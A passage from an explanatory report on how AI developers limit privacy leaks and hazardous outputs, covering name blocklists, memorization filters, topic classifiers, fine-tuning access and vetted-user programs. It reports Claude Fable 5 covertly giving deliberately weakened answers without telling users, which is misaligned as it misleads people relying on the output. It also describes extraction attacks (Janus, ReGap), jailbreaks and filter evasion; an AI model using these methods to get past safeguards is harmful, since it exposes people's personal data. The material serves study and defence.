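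A distinctive error message also reveals who is on the list. Users found six names within a few days by trying different ones, and people who may have wanted less attention got international press coverage. OpenAI called Mayer's block a mistake but left the other five in place, which gave the impression that those were deliberate. An ordinary refusal would have made the list harder to discover, but it would also have made it harder for users to tell a block from a gap in the model's knowledge.

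Blocking six names causes little trouble overall, but Binns and Edwards report that Google handled about three million requests to remove search results about people in the first five years after Europeans gained that right. A list that long would probably contain most common names, and ChatGPT would become useless for questions about many people who had not asked to be blocked.

### Refusing by type of information

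A developer can avoid keeping a list by training the model to refuse certain types of request, whoever they concern. OpenAI (2025) says it fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when the information is available online. It also trains them to repeat less of their training data and lets people ask it to remove verifiable personal data from the models' outputs.

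This training can protect people who have never heard of OpenAI, and it doesn't block answers about others who share their names. But the overview includes no figures for how often the refusals work, and the 2023 attack shows that this kind of training can fail badly.

This training doesn't help someone in Hood's position. "Who is Brian Hood?" is an ordinary question about a public official, and he complained that the answer was false. OpenAI could train a model to avoid discussing particular people at all, but Binns and Edwards warn that this would make it much less useful for tasks that require information about those people.

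### Exact copies and near copies

Another kind of filter compares the model's output with its training data and blocks long exact matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter of this kind. In 2022 it blocked suggestions that matched roughly 150 characters of public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, argue that a filter that blocks only exact copies still lets through much memorized text. With such a filter on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers changed the style of the prompt, for instance by giving the variables French names, Copilot produced the same function in the new style. Even without such changes, when given the beginning of a heavily duplicated text, Copilot sometimes continued it with small differences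 in spelling, capitalization or spacing, and the result passed the filter.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one, which they call MemFree, and tested it on the GPT-Neo models. It works token by token:

1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter checks whether this token would complete a ten-token sequence that is on its list of sequences from the training data.
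3. If so, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

The list is stored as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that detects every sequence on the list but occasionally flags one that isn't. A list of the repeated sequences in the 800-gigabyte Pile takes up 1.6 gigabytes. It omits rare sequences because models are less likely to memorize them.

MemFree made the output considerably less similar to the training text, especially for passages repeated many times in that text. But the models often avoided a forbidden token by using a synonym, a misspelling or "&" for "and", then continued with the memorized passage, and a reader would call some of the results copies. The researchers also tested models with no filter, using a standard score of text overlap to count close copies as well as exact ones. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages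 counted as memorized. They caution that the score is crude and that people might not regard every passage above the threshold as a copy.

For contact details, short length is a bigger problem than paraphrase. A phone number has about a dozen characters, so it passes a filter that looks for matches of 150 characters. A shorter minimum would catch more numbers, but it would also block ordinary phrases that occur in the training data. A number is also just as useful to a caller in a different format, such as "555 6789" instead of "555-6789". Many of the near copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers.

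An exact-match filter can also leak information. If it blocks a continuation that would otherwise have appeared, an attacker has good evidence that the text is on the filter's list, and so has carried out a form of membership inference.

Later experiments support Ippolito and colleagues' argument. Researchers extracted long copies of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whatever output checks Google used in 2025 did not reliably stop even long copies. The leaks from the *Hubble* models trained on paraphrased biographies are more worrying for privacy, because an exact-match filter may find no long string to block.

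### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

For hazardous content, developers rely more on classifiers that detect particular subjects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

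According to Anthropic's launch announcement, fewer than 5% of sessions on average involved such a fallback. The rate varied widely between users because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. A biologist might have met the fallback constantly, while an accountant never saw it. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It broadened the restrictions because the new model could do real scientific work, some of it with both medical and military uses. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

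Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

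Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a narrower biology filter. The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about which content to flag, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now reached Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

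The new boundary still includes a safety margin, so the classifier flags requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses.

Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity filter with the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

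False alarms have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Users who can see a fallback can at least rephrase the question or go elsewhere. At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard that they could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Secrecy makes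 a filter harder to probe, but a user with a legitimate request may unknowingly rely on a bad answer.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them come from people who want help with a biological weapon. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other requests.

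| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 flagged requests are harmful, about one in 1,050. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of other requests that it wrongly flags, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

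πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When the share of harmful requests, π, is very small, the share of alarms that are correct depends mainly on how the false alarm rate, f, compares with π. If false alarms fell by 85% and nothing else changed, about one alarm in 160 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against a user. If the service closed the account behind every flag, it would punish users for about a thousand innocent requests for each harmful one. Human review is also impractical, since reviewing the flagged requests at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours a day. Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes the errors less harmful, because a student whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer.

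Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than one. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic required all traffic on them to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. But false alarms on an account aren't independent of each other, since a virologist may trigger the biology classifier every working day for the same innocent reason.

### Describing a topic and describing a person

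It is easier to train a classifier to recognize a hazardous topic than to account for the individual wishes of millions of people. Anthropic could put its biology policy into one set of rules for all users of Fable 5, and the classifier needs no information about the people mentioned in a request. Experts still have to judge where to draw the boundary, because legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Once the experts have decided how to treat a certain kind of question, the developer can generate thousands of training examples of it.

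Whether an answer violates someone's privacy depends on facts that are often missing from the question and the answer. A plumber may want a chatbot to give out her mobile number, while a woman hiding from a violent former husband may be in danger if it gives out hers. The two answers could be identical apart from the name and number. To treat them differently, a filter would need information about which person the name refers to, what she wants and whether she has changed her mind.

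Even the six people whose names were blocked had different wishes. Scorza had written about having his data deleted. Turley had expected OpenAI to correct the false story and objected to being erased, and Zittrain had made no request. Their names all triggered the same error message. To record everyone's wishes properly, OpenAI would need a database of people who want to be left alone, with enough detail to distinguish them from their namesakes. That database would itself be sensitive personal data and a tempting target for theft.

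Binns and Edwards suggest training a model to recognise prompts likely to draw out personal data, then warning the user or rewriting the prompt. This treats privacy as a restricted topic, like virology, and it could work reasonably well for home addresses and medical records. But it would apply the same rule to everyone, so it could also withhold a plumber's business phone number, and the plumber would lose some calls from customers.

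## Access to fine-tuning

A customer with *fine-tuning access* uploads a file of example prompts and answers, and the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them until it gives similar answers. The customer then uses this copy through the API. Companies mostly fine-tune models to get a particular tone or format, and a few dozen examples can be enough, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024).

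A fine-tuned model can memorize the customer's examples. For instance, if a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient letters, the model may repeat them to anyone who can use it. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the letters out of the fine-tuning data. But a customer can also use fine-tuning to extract data from the model's original training, including details about strangers that the standard model doesn't give when asked.

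### Why a little training can bring information back

Training a chatbot to refuse certain requests changes its answers much more than what it has memorized. A customer who fine-tunes the chatbot on questions about people paired with direct answers trains it to stop refusing.

The fine-tuning itself may also leave the original weights untouched. Microsoft's guide to fine-tuning OpenAI's models on its Azure service describes a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In place of a large weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model uses

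W + BA,

where B and A are two much smaller matrices, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. Whatever W encoded before the fine-tuning, it still encodes afterwards.

Refusal is only one reason a model may not give an address it saw in training. As a model trains on new text, it can lose the ability to produce text it saw earlier, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. Fine-tuning might restore some of that ability.

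After fine-tuning, a model may guess an email address correctly without having memorized it, because the examples can teach it a pattern such as first.last@enron.com. To distinguish memorization from guessing, researchers need to test the same fine-tuning on a model that was never trained on the addresses being tested.

### Ten examples from the Enron emails

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to customers in August 2023. Within months, Chen, Yan and colleagues used it to extract email addresses (*The Janus Interface*, 2023). Their attack, Janus, assumes the attacker already has a few real pairs of names and email addresses from the model's training data. The attacker turns each pair into a question and answer, fine-tunes the model on them briefly, and then asks the same question about other people.

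After training on ten pairs from the Enron archive, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the correct email address for 699 of 1,000 other people. The researchers also tried jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 produced an email address 83% of the time, but none was correct, so refusal was not the only obstacle. Adding five genuine pairs to the jailbreak prompt did not help.

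The figure of 699 probably overstates how much the model remembered. Ten examples are enough to show a model the company's usual address pattern. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues ran further tests on GPT-2, where they could control the training data. They trained it on personal data, then on Wikipedia articles until it had forgotten most of that data, and finally applied Janus with 30 genuine pairs. These are the shares of correct answers from the largest version of GPT-2:

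| What the attacker asked for | Before Janus | After Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in the Enron archive | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Only those outside enron.com | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in European court judgments | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers, given a username | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Without the enron.com addresses, the success rate fell by about 90%. In another test, fine-tuning the model on 50 examples that all ended in yahoo.com changed its guesses, nearly 90% of which then ended in yahoo.com too.

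The social security numbers are better evidence of memorization, because a username gives no clue to the number. The model gave about 34 of the 1,618 numbers correctly after the attack, compared with one before it. That rate is low, but guessing is very unlikely to explain it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the smallest GPT-2's internal representations of the name-and-address pairs before the forgetting, after it, and after Janus. The forgetting had mostly altered the last layer, and fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs brought that layer close to its earlier state. Fine-tuning on pairs the model had never trained on worked less well, although they would have taught it the same patterns. This suggests that the original pairs did more than show the model what an address looks like.

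The result for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, is harder to interpret. Meta had tried to exclude websites with a lot of personal information from the training data, and Chen and colleagues think the Enron emails were probably left out too. After fine-tuning on 100 Enron pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version got no addresses right. This fits the view that GPT-3.5 was drawing on memory. But the address pattern alone should have produced at least a few correct answers, so the failure may also reflect another weakness of the smaller model.

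Fine-tuning Llama 2 through Azure cost less than $20. Neither Azure nor OpenAI blocked the attack, and OpenAI acknowledged the GPT-3.5 results when the researchers reported them.

### News articles from ChatGPT

Guessing is a much less plausible explanation when a model reproduces long passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2023 study of ChatGPT and reported two attacks that undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Together, the attacks recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

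In one attack, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API. Cooper (2026), a co-author, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that they did this to disable the model's alignment so that it would produce text from its earlier training. The fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. As in 2023, the researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

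The attack altered only the researchers' own copy of ChatGPT, so other users still had the standard, aligned model. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has to consider what each customer can extract from their own copy, as well as what the public can extract from the standard model.

The developer still hosts every copy, so it can check the uploaded examples, filter the answers and close an account. In 2024 OpenAI said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Chen and colleagues recommend screening uploads strictly. They found such screening in an experimental GPT-4 service, but other researchers had shown that an attacker could get past it by mixing in many irrelevant examples.

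Screening fine-tuning files for personal information, such as names and addresses, would miss some attacks because their files contain none. *Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a chatbot on questions deliberately paired with wrong answers, without the usual chat format. This is meant to weaken the model's alignment before the attacker sends prompts that make it uncertain about what comes next.

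### Training a model on its own guesses

Janus needs some genuine personal data to start with. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGap, an attack that uses the model's own guesses instead.

They took 3,000 addresses from the Enron archive and made a name from each one, so that alice.smith@domain.com would become "Alice Smith". They trained six small models on the pairs, then on Wikipedia text to make the addresses harder to recall. They set aside 100 of the pairs as targets. The attack then had four steps:

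1. Ask the model for each person's address six times, once taking the most probable token at each step and five times with random sampling.
2. Discard any answer that does not look like an email address.
3. Keep the 50 answers that the model itself considers most probable, whether or not they are correct.
4. Fine-tune the model on those 50 answers and ask about the targets again.

The third step keeps the answers with the lowest perplexity given the question. An attacker therefore needs access to token probabilities as well as fine-tuning, and downloadable weights are the easiest way to get both.

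The table shows how many of the 100 target addresses each model gave correctly. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on 50 guesses picked at random and on 50 genuine pairs. They had no matching run with genuine pairs for the largest model.

| Model | Before | Random guesses | ReGap | Genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
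| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | – |

ReGap added between 6 and 21 percentage points. Even random guesses helped every model, and for some models the selection step made little difference.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own mistakes. Li and colleagues explain it with gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would have to change to alter the model's error. Let g_T be the gradient of the error on the target addresses and g_S the gradient of the error on the selected guesses. A small training step of size η on the guesses changes the error on the targets by approximately

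−η · (g_T · g_S).

The error on the targets falls if the dot product is positive, which means both sets of examples push the weights in broadly similar directions. Training on a wrong address for one person can still make the model better at answering a name with the right kind of address, and this may help it produce the addresses it did learn for other people. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers measured how closely the directions agreed, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. Genuine pairs scored 0.81, guesses selected by an earlier version of the method scored 0.63, and random guesses scored 0.03.

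The attack also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on guesses about people who appeared nowhere in the data. GPT-2 Medium then produced 57.3 correct addresses, up from 42, and GPT-2 Large produced 69, up from 55. None of the guesses in this test matched a target address, so the models could not have copied the answers from the fine-tuning data.

To test for memory, the researchers prepared a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left the 100 target pairs out of its training. It gave 13 correct addresses, presumably by constructing them from the names. They then applied the exact weight changes that had raised the first model from 42 to 63, and the second model still gave 13. The fine-tuning helped only the model that had seen the targets, so it had not improved guessing in general. This is stronger evidence of memory than the GPT-3.5 result in Janus, which had no such comparison, but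 it comes from one small model.

ReGap failed when the addresses had no connection to the names. Li and colleagues paired invented people with random 12-character addresses. After the first training, the model produced 95% of the addresses correctly. After training on the Wikipedia text, it produced 1%, and ReGap raised this to no more than 2%. A phone number is about as arbitrary as a random address, so ReGap would probably recover few phone numbers. ReGap also did little in a test on real addresses outside enron.com, where fine-tuning on genuine pairs raised recovery from 46% to about 81%, so an attacker with some real examples is still much better off.

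The attack was equally ineffective after deliberate unlearning. The researchers made two versions of GPT-2 Medium using negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from chosen answers. One produced 71% of the addresses before ReGap and 71.3% after it. The other, with stronger unlearning, produced 32% both times. They tried only one unlearning method, and other studies have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning. All six models in the main test had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the data came from Enron, so it is unclear how well ReGap would work on a large commercial model.

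### The dispute over whole books

The largest claims about fine-tuning concern books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn plot summaries into finished prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. It reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

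Cooper published a detailed critique in September 2026, after people considering copyright lawsuits asked about the paper. Cooper helped write the ChatGPT study and earlier work measuring memorized books, and so has a professional interest in how others measure memorization. But Cooper's main objections rest on the paper's own definitions and published code.

The 85–90% figure measures coverage, the share of a book's words that the fine-tuned model reproduced in at least one answer. The researchers split each book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one at about half its length. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 separate expansions of each summary. A program counted a word as covered if it was part of a run of five or more words that appeared in both an answer and the book, ignoring five-word runs that were already in the prompt.

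Cooper's first objection is that five words are too few. Researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches are often coincidences. More attempts make coincidences more likely. A book with 300 excerpts gives 30,000 answers, so a phrase that appears by chance in one answer in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In 24 of its 243 results, the paper reported coverage between 20% and 51%, although no single answer reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

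The prompts may also leak the text. Cooper invented an example summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go down to the marsh. A model could easily turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. The program would count all eight words as memorized, because the summary shares no run of five words with that sentence.

Running the same procedure on books published too late to be in the training data could show how much coverage arises in these ways, because any coverage in this negative control would be a false alarm. Liu and colleagues did not do this. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books and reported that extraction was close to zero. But Cooper points out that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after this training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.2%. GPT-4o had scored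 6.3% before any fine-tuning. Its longest verbatim passage was 18 words both before and after, so coverage can triple without the model copying any longer passage.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, since neither luck nor a summary can account for hundreds of consecutive words. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in commercial models. But the evidence does not support the claim that these models reproduced most of a book. Some of the coverage surely comes from memorization, but without a negative control nobody can say how much. Subtracting the 19.4% would not give the answer, because training on real novels may make a model better at turning summaries into novel-like prose.

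The procedure is also an impractical way to obtain a book. An attacker needs the book to write the summaries, and again to find the matching fragments and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o answers alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 per book.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. On July 2, it stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

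*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompts are now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. As a result, the company wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." OpenAI has not presented the shutdown as a privacy measure.

The closure will nevertheless stop customers from using the service for attacks like Janus. It will also make the research harder to check. Anyone who wants to run the missing control on GPT-4o must already be an active fine-tuning customer and has about a month left to start.

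Other companies continued to sell fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. In May 2026 Sawers reported that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Customers can also pay for services that fine-tune open models. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3.1 through Thinking Machines' Tinker service. If such a service closed or began to screen uploads, a customer with enough computing power could download an open model and fine-tune it privately.

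## Structured access: fewer restrictions for vetted users

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 examine a question without information about who asked it, so they treat a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack the same way. Structured access lets the developer lift some restrictions for users whose identity and work it has checked.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for checking users in biology because software can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be dangerous. Software can compare a newly designed protein with known pathogens, but a threat unlike any of them may pass that check. The paper proposes checks modeled on what banks do, since banks must verify their customers' identities and watch their accounts for suspicious patterns.

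### The parts of a program

| Part | What happens | Effect on someone trying to extract hazardous content |
|---|---|---|
| Application | An organisation states who will use the model and why | Deters people who want to stay anonymous |
| Checks | The developer verifies identity, employer and purpose | Keeps out impostors, if the checks work |
| Terms of use | The organisation accepts limits and liability | Deters misuse by people with something to lose |
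| Less restricted version | The developer lifts some filters | Makes extraction easier in the approved field |
| Logging | The developer or customer stores prompts and answers | Helps detect attacks spread over many requests |
| Withdrawal | The developer suspends the account | Stops further extraction |

Logging is important because many attacks depend on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Hundreds of variations from one account are conspicuous, even though each may look harmless on its own.

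Reviewers can also compare the logs with the user's application. Feldman and colleagues describe a researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza proteins. A reviewer can let her continue if she applied to work on influenza vaccines, but should investigate if she said she was analysing mitochondrial genomes. Suppose a tool has 1,000 approved users, of whom 200 work on vaccines and regularly produce virus-like sequences, and one other does so for no obvious reason. A filter on the sequences alone would flag all 201. Comparing the sequences with users' stated purposes would flag only the one without an obvious reason, but would miss a malicious vaccine researcher.

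None of these parts changes the weights, so if the model memorized a dangerous genetic sequence, the sequence stays in them even after the developer turns an applicant away. An attacker who can get past the filters on the public version doesn't need to apply for vetted access.

### OpenAI's programs for biologists

An organisation that wants to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant must have a verifiable identity and affiliation and the authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the program.

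Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. False information on the form counts as a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion without a refund.

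Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. Models may give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

OpenAI has a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models. It launched the first model on April 16, 2026, for qualified business customers in the United States, and opened access to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an applicant must be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. During the earlier preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form also led applicants to a government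 ID check.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two levels of access now available. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. Both levels are for internal work only, so an approved company can't build a product that gives the model's answers to people outside the company.

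The GPT-Rosalind program controls access to a general ability as well as to memorized text. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics helped test the first version of the model on unpublished RNA sequences, which the model could not have memorized. OpenAI reports that the best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences do.

### One model, two names

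Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable, and its version for vetted users, Claude Mythos, differ only in their safeguards. Before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks, with its classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them to a weaker model. Fable 5 made no progress. The classifiers had suppressed its ability without removing it, since Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world, uses the same underlying model.

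Anthropic lifts only the safeguards that affect a user's field. Scientists in its Life Sciences Verification Program get safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. A second program, for cybersecurity, has had three levels of access since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists ordinary paid subscriptions among the plans whose users can apply.

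Eligibility for the Mythos models changed several times in 2026. Mythos 5 first went to partners in Project Glasswing, in which organisations use Anthropic's models to secure critical software. Anthropic then suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5. After export controls were lifted, it restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the US government's approval. Mythos 5.1 was also limited to US organisations at first. The current version, released in November, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

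### Access for researchers and auditors

Outsiders who want to measure what a model has memorized need a different kind of access. OpenAI gives researchers API credits to use within a year. The researchers must still follow its usage policies, and a safety researcher who thinks OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal. OpenAI could easily make this mistake with someone measuring memorization, because an extraction test looks much like an extraction attack.

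Credits pay for more queries, but more queries may not be enough. Suppose an auditor samples 3,000 answers to one prompt and never sees a particular phone number. She can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives the number in fewer than about one in a thousand answers. Testing 10,000 people's numbers this way would take 30 million samples. If she had the log probability of every token, she could calculate how likely the model is to give each number without sampling.

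Even then she would have tested only one prompt. In 2023 ChatGPT seemed to leak almost no training data until researchers asked it to repeat a word forever. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that an auditor who can see a model's weights and internal states can run stronger attacks and fine-tune the model, while one who has its training data and documentation can design better-targeted tests. The training data is especially useful for phone numbers, because an auditor can check whether a number was in it.

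An auditor can do much of this without downloading the model. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access, such as letting auditors run their tests through a controlled interface or work at a secure site. To measure memorization, an auditor could submit a list of real phone numbers mixed with invented ones to a scoring service run by the developer, which would return the probability the model assigns to each. If the real numbers scored much higher, the model had probably memorized some of them.

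A scoring service would also be a powerful tool for extracting personal information. A dishonest auditor who knew a victim's area code could submit all ten million possible phone numbers and pick the one with the highest score. The developer would need to cap and log queries. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides models into three tiers by purpose and capability, and would require structured access for auditors in the upper two. It proposes that regulators or independent institutes administer the tiers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whom to admit.

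### Why personal data fits badly

The OpenAI and Anthropic programs described above cover biology and cybersecurity, fields in which employers can vouch for users. A biologist's employer can confirm that she designs vaccines, and this work explains most of her questions. Feldman and colleagues add that most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, so people with a serious use for such tools usually have the support of an institution.

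No profession has a general need for strangers' home addresses, though police officers, debt collectors and reporters sometimes have good reason to find a particular person. A verified police officer may properly look up a witness and later improperly look up his former wife. To tell the two requests apart, the developer would have to investigate each one. It might also need to ask the former wife, who may have no account and not know that anyone is looking for her.

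A language model is also an unreliable source of addresses, because the address it gives may be years out of date or a guess. People with a legal right to an address can usually get it from an official register, so they would gain little from a less restricted model, whereas a biologist may get help that she can't easily find elsewhere.

Lifting the biology filters for a scientist leaves the other safeguards in place and does not entitle her to anyone's address. But Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so any address that one has memorized, the other has too. A filter for biology or hacking would probably not have blocked the repeated-word prompt that got ChatGPT to output memorized training data.

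Identity checks would be more useful for people asking about themselves. A developer could confirm that a phone number belongs to the woman making the request, then let her test without filters whether the model reveals it. If the number didn't appear, she would face the same uncertainty as the auditor.

### Logs of what users ask

Companies need records to monitor users, and the records often contain personal data. Prompts from a hospital or law firm, for example, may describe its patients or clients. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. This mainly affected businesses with *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep their data. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, three versions each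 of Fable and Mythos, and describes the 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic keeps data longer if it is part of a safety investigation or if the law requires it.

Anthropic has said it won't train models on these records. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example when an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These measures don't help a hospital that isn't allowed to let Anthropic store the records.

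Anthropic designed a system that lets such customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI was testing a related system in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but does not see the prompts or answers.

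A bank will want to know if a thief is using its account, so warning the bank works well. But if an organisation obtained access in order to misuse it, a warning sent only to that organisation will reach the culprits.

Anthropic began introducing its system in phases in autumn 2026. Until the system is available, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had zero data retention can keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2. These customers have fewer restrictions than the public, and Anthropic does not keep the 30 days of their records that it would otherwise use to detect slow attacks.

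Vetting creates sensitive records. When Anthropic verifies someone's identity, a contractor called Persona collects and holds the person's ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images, but it can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

### Who is left out

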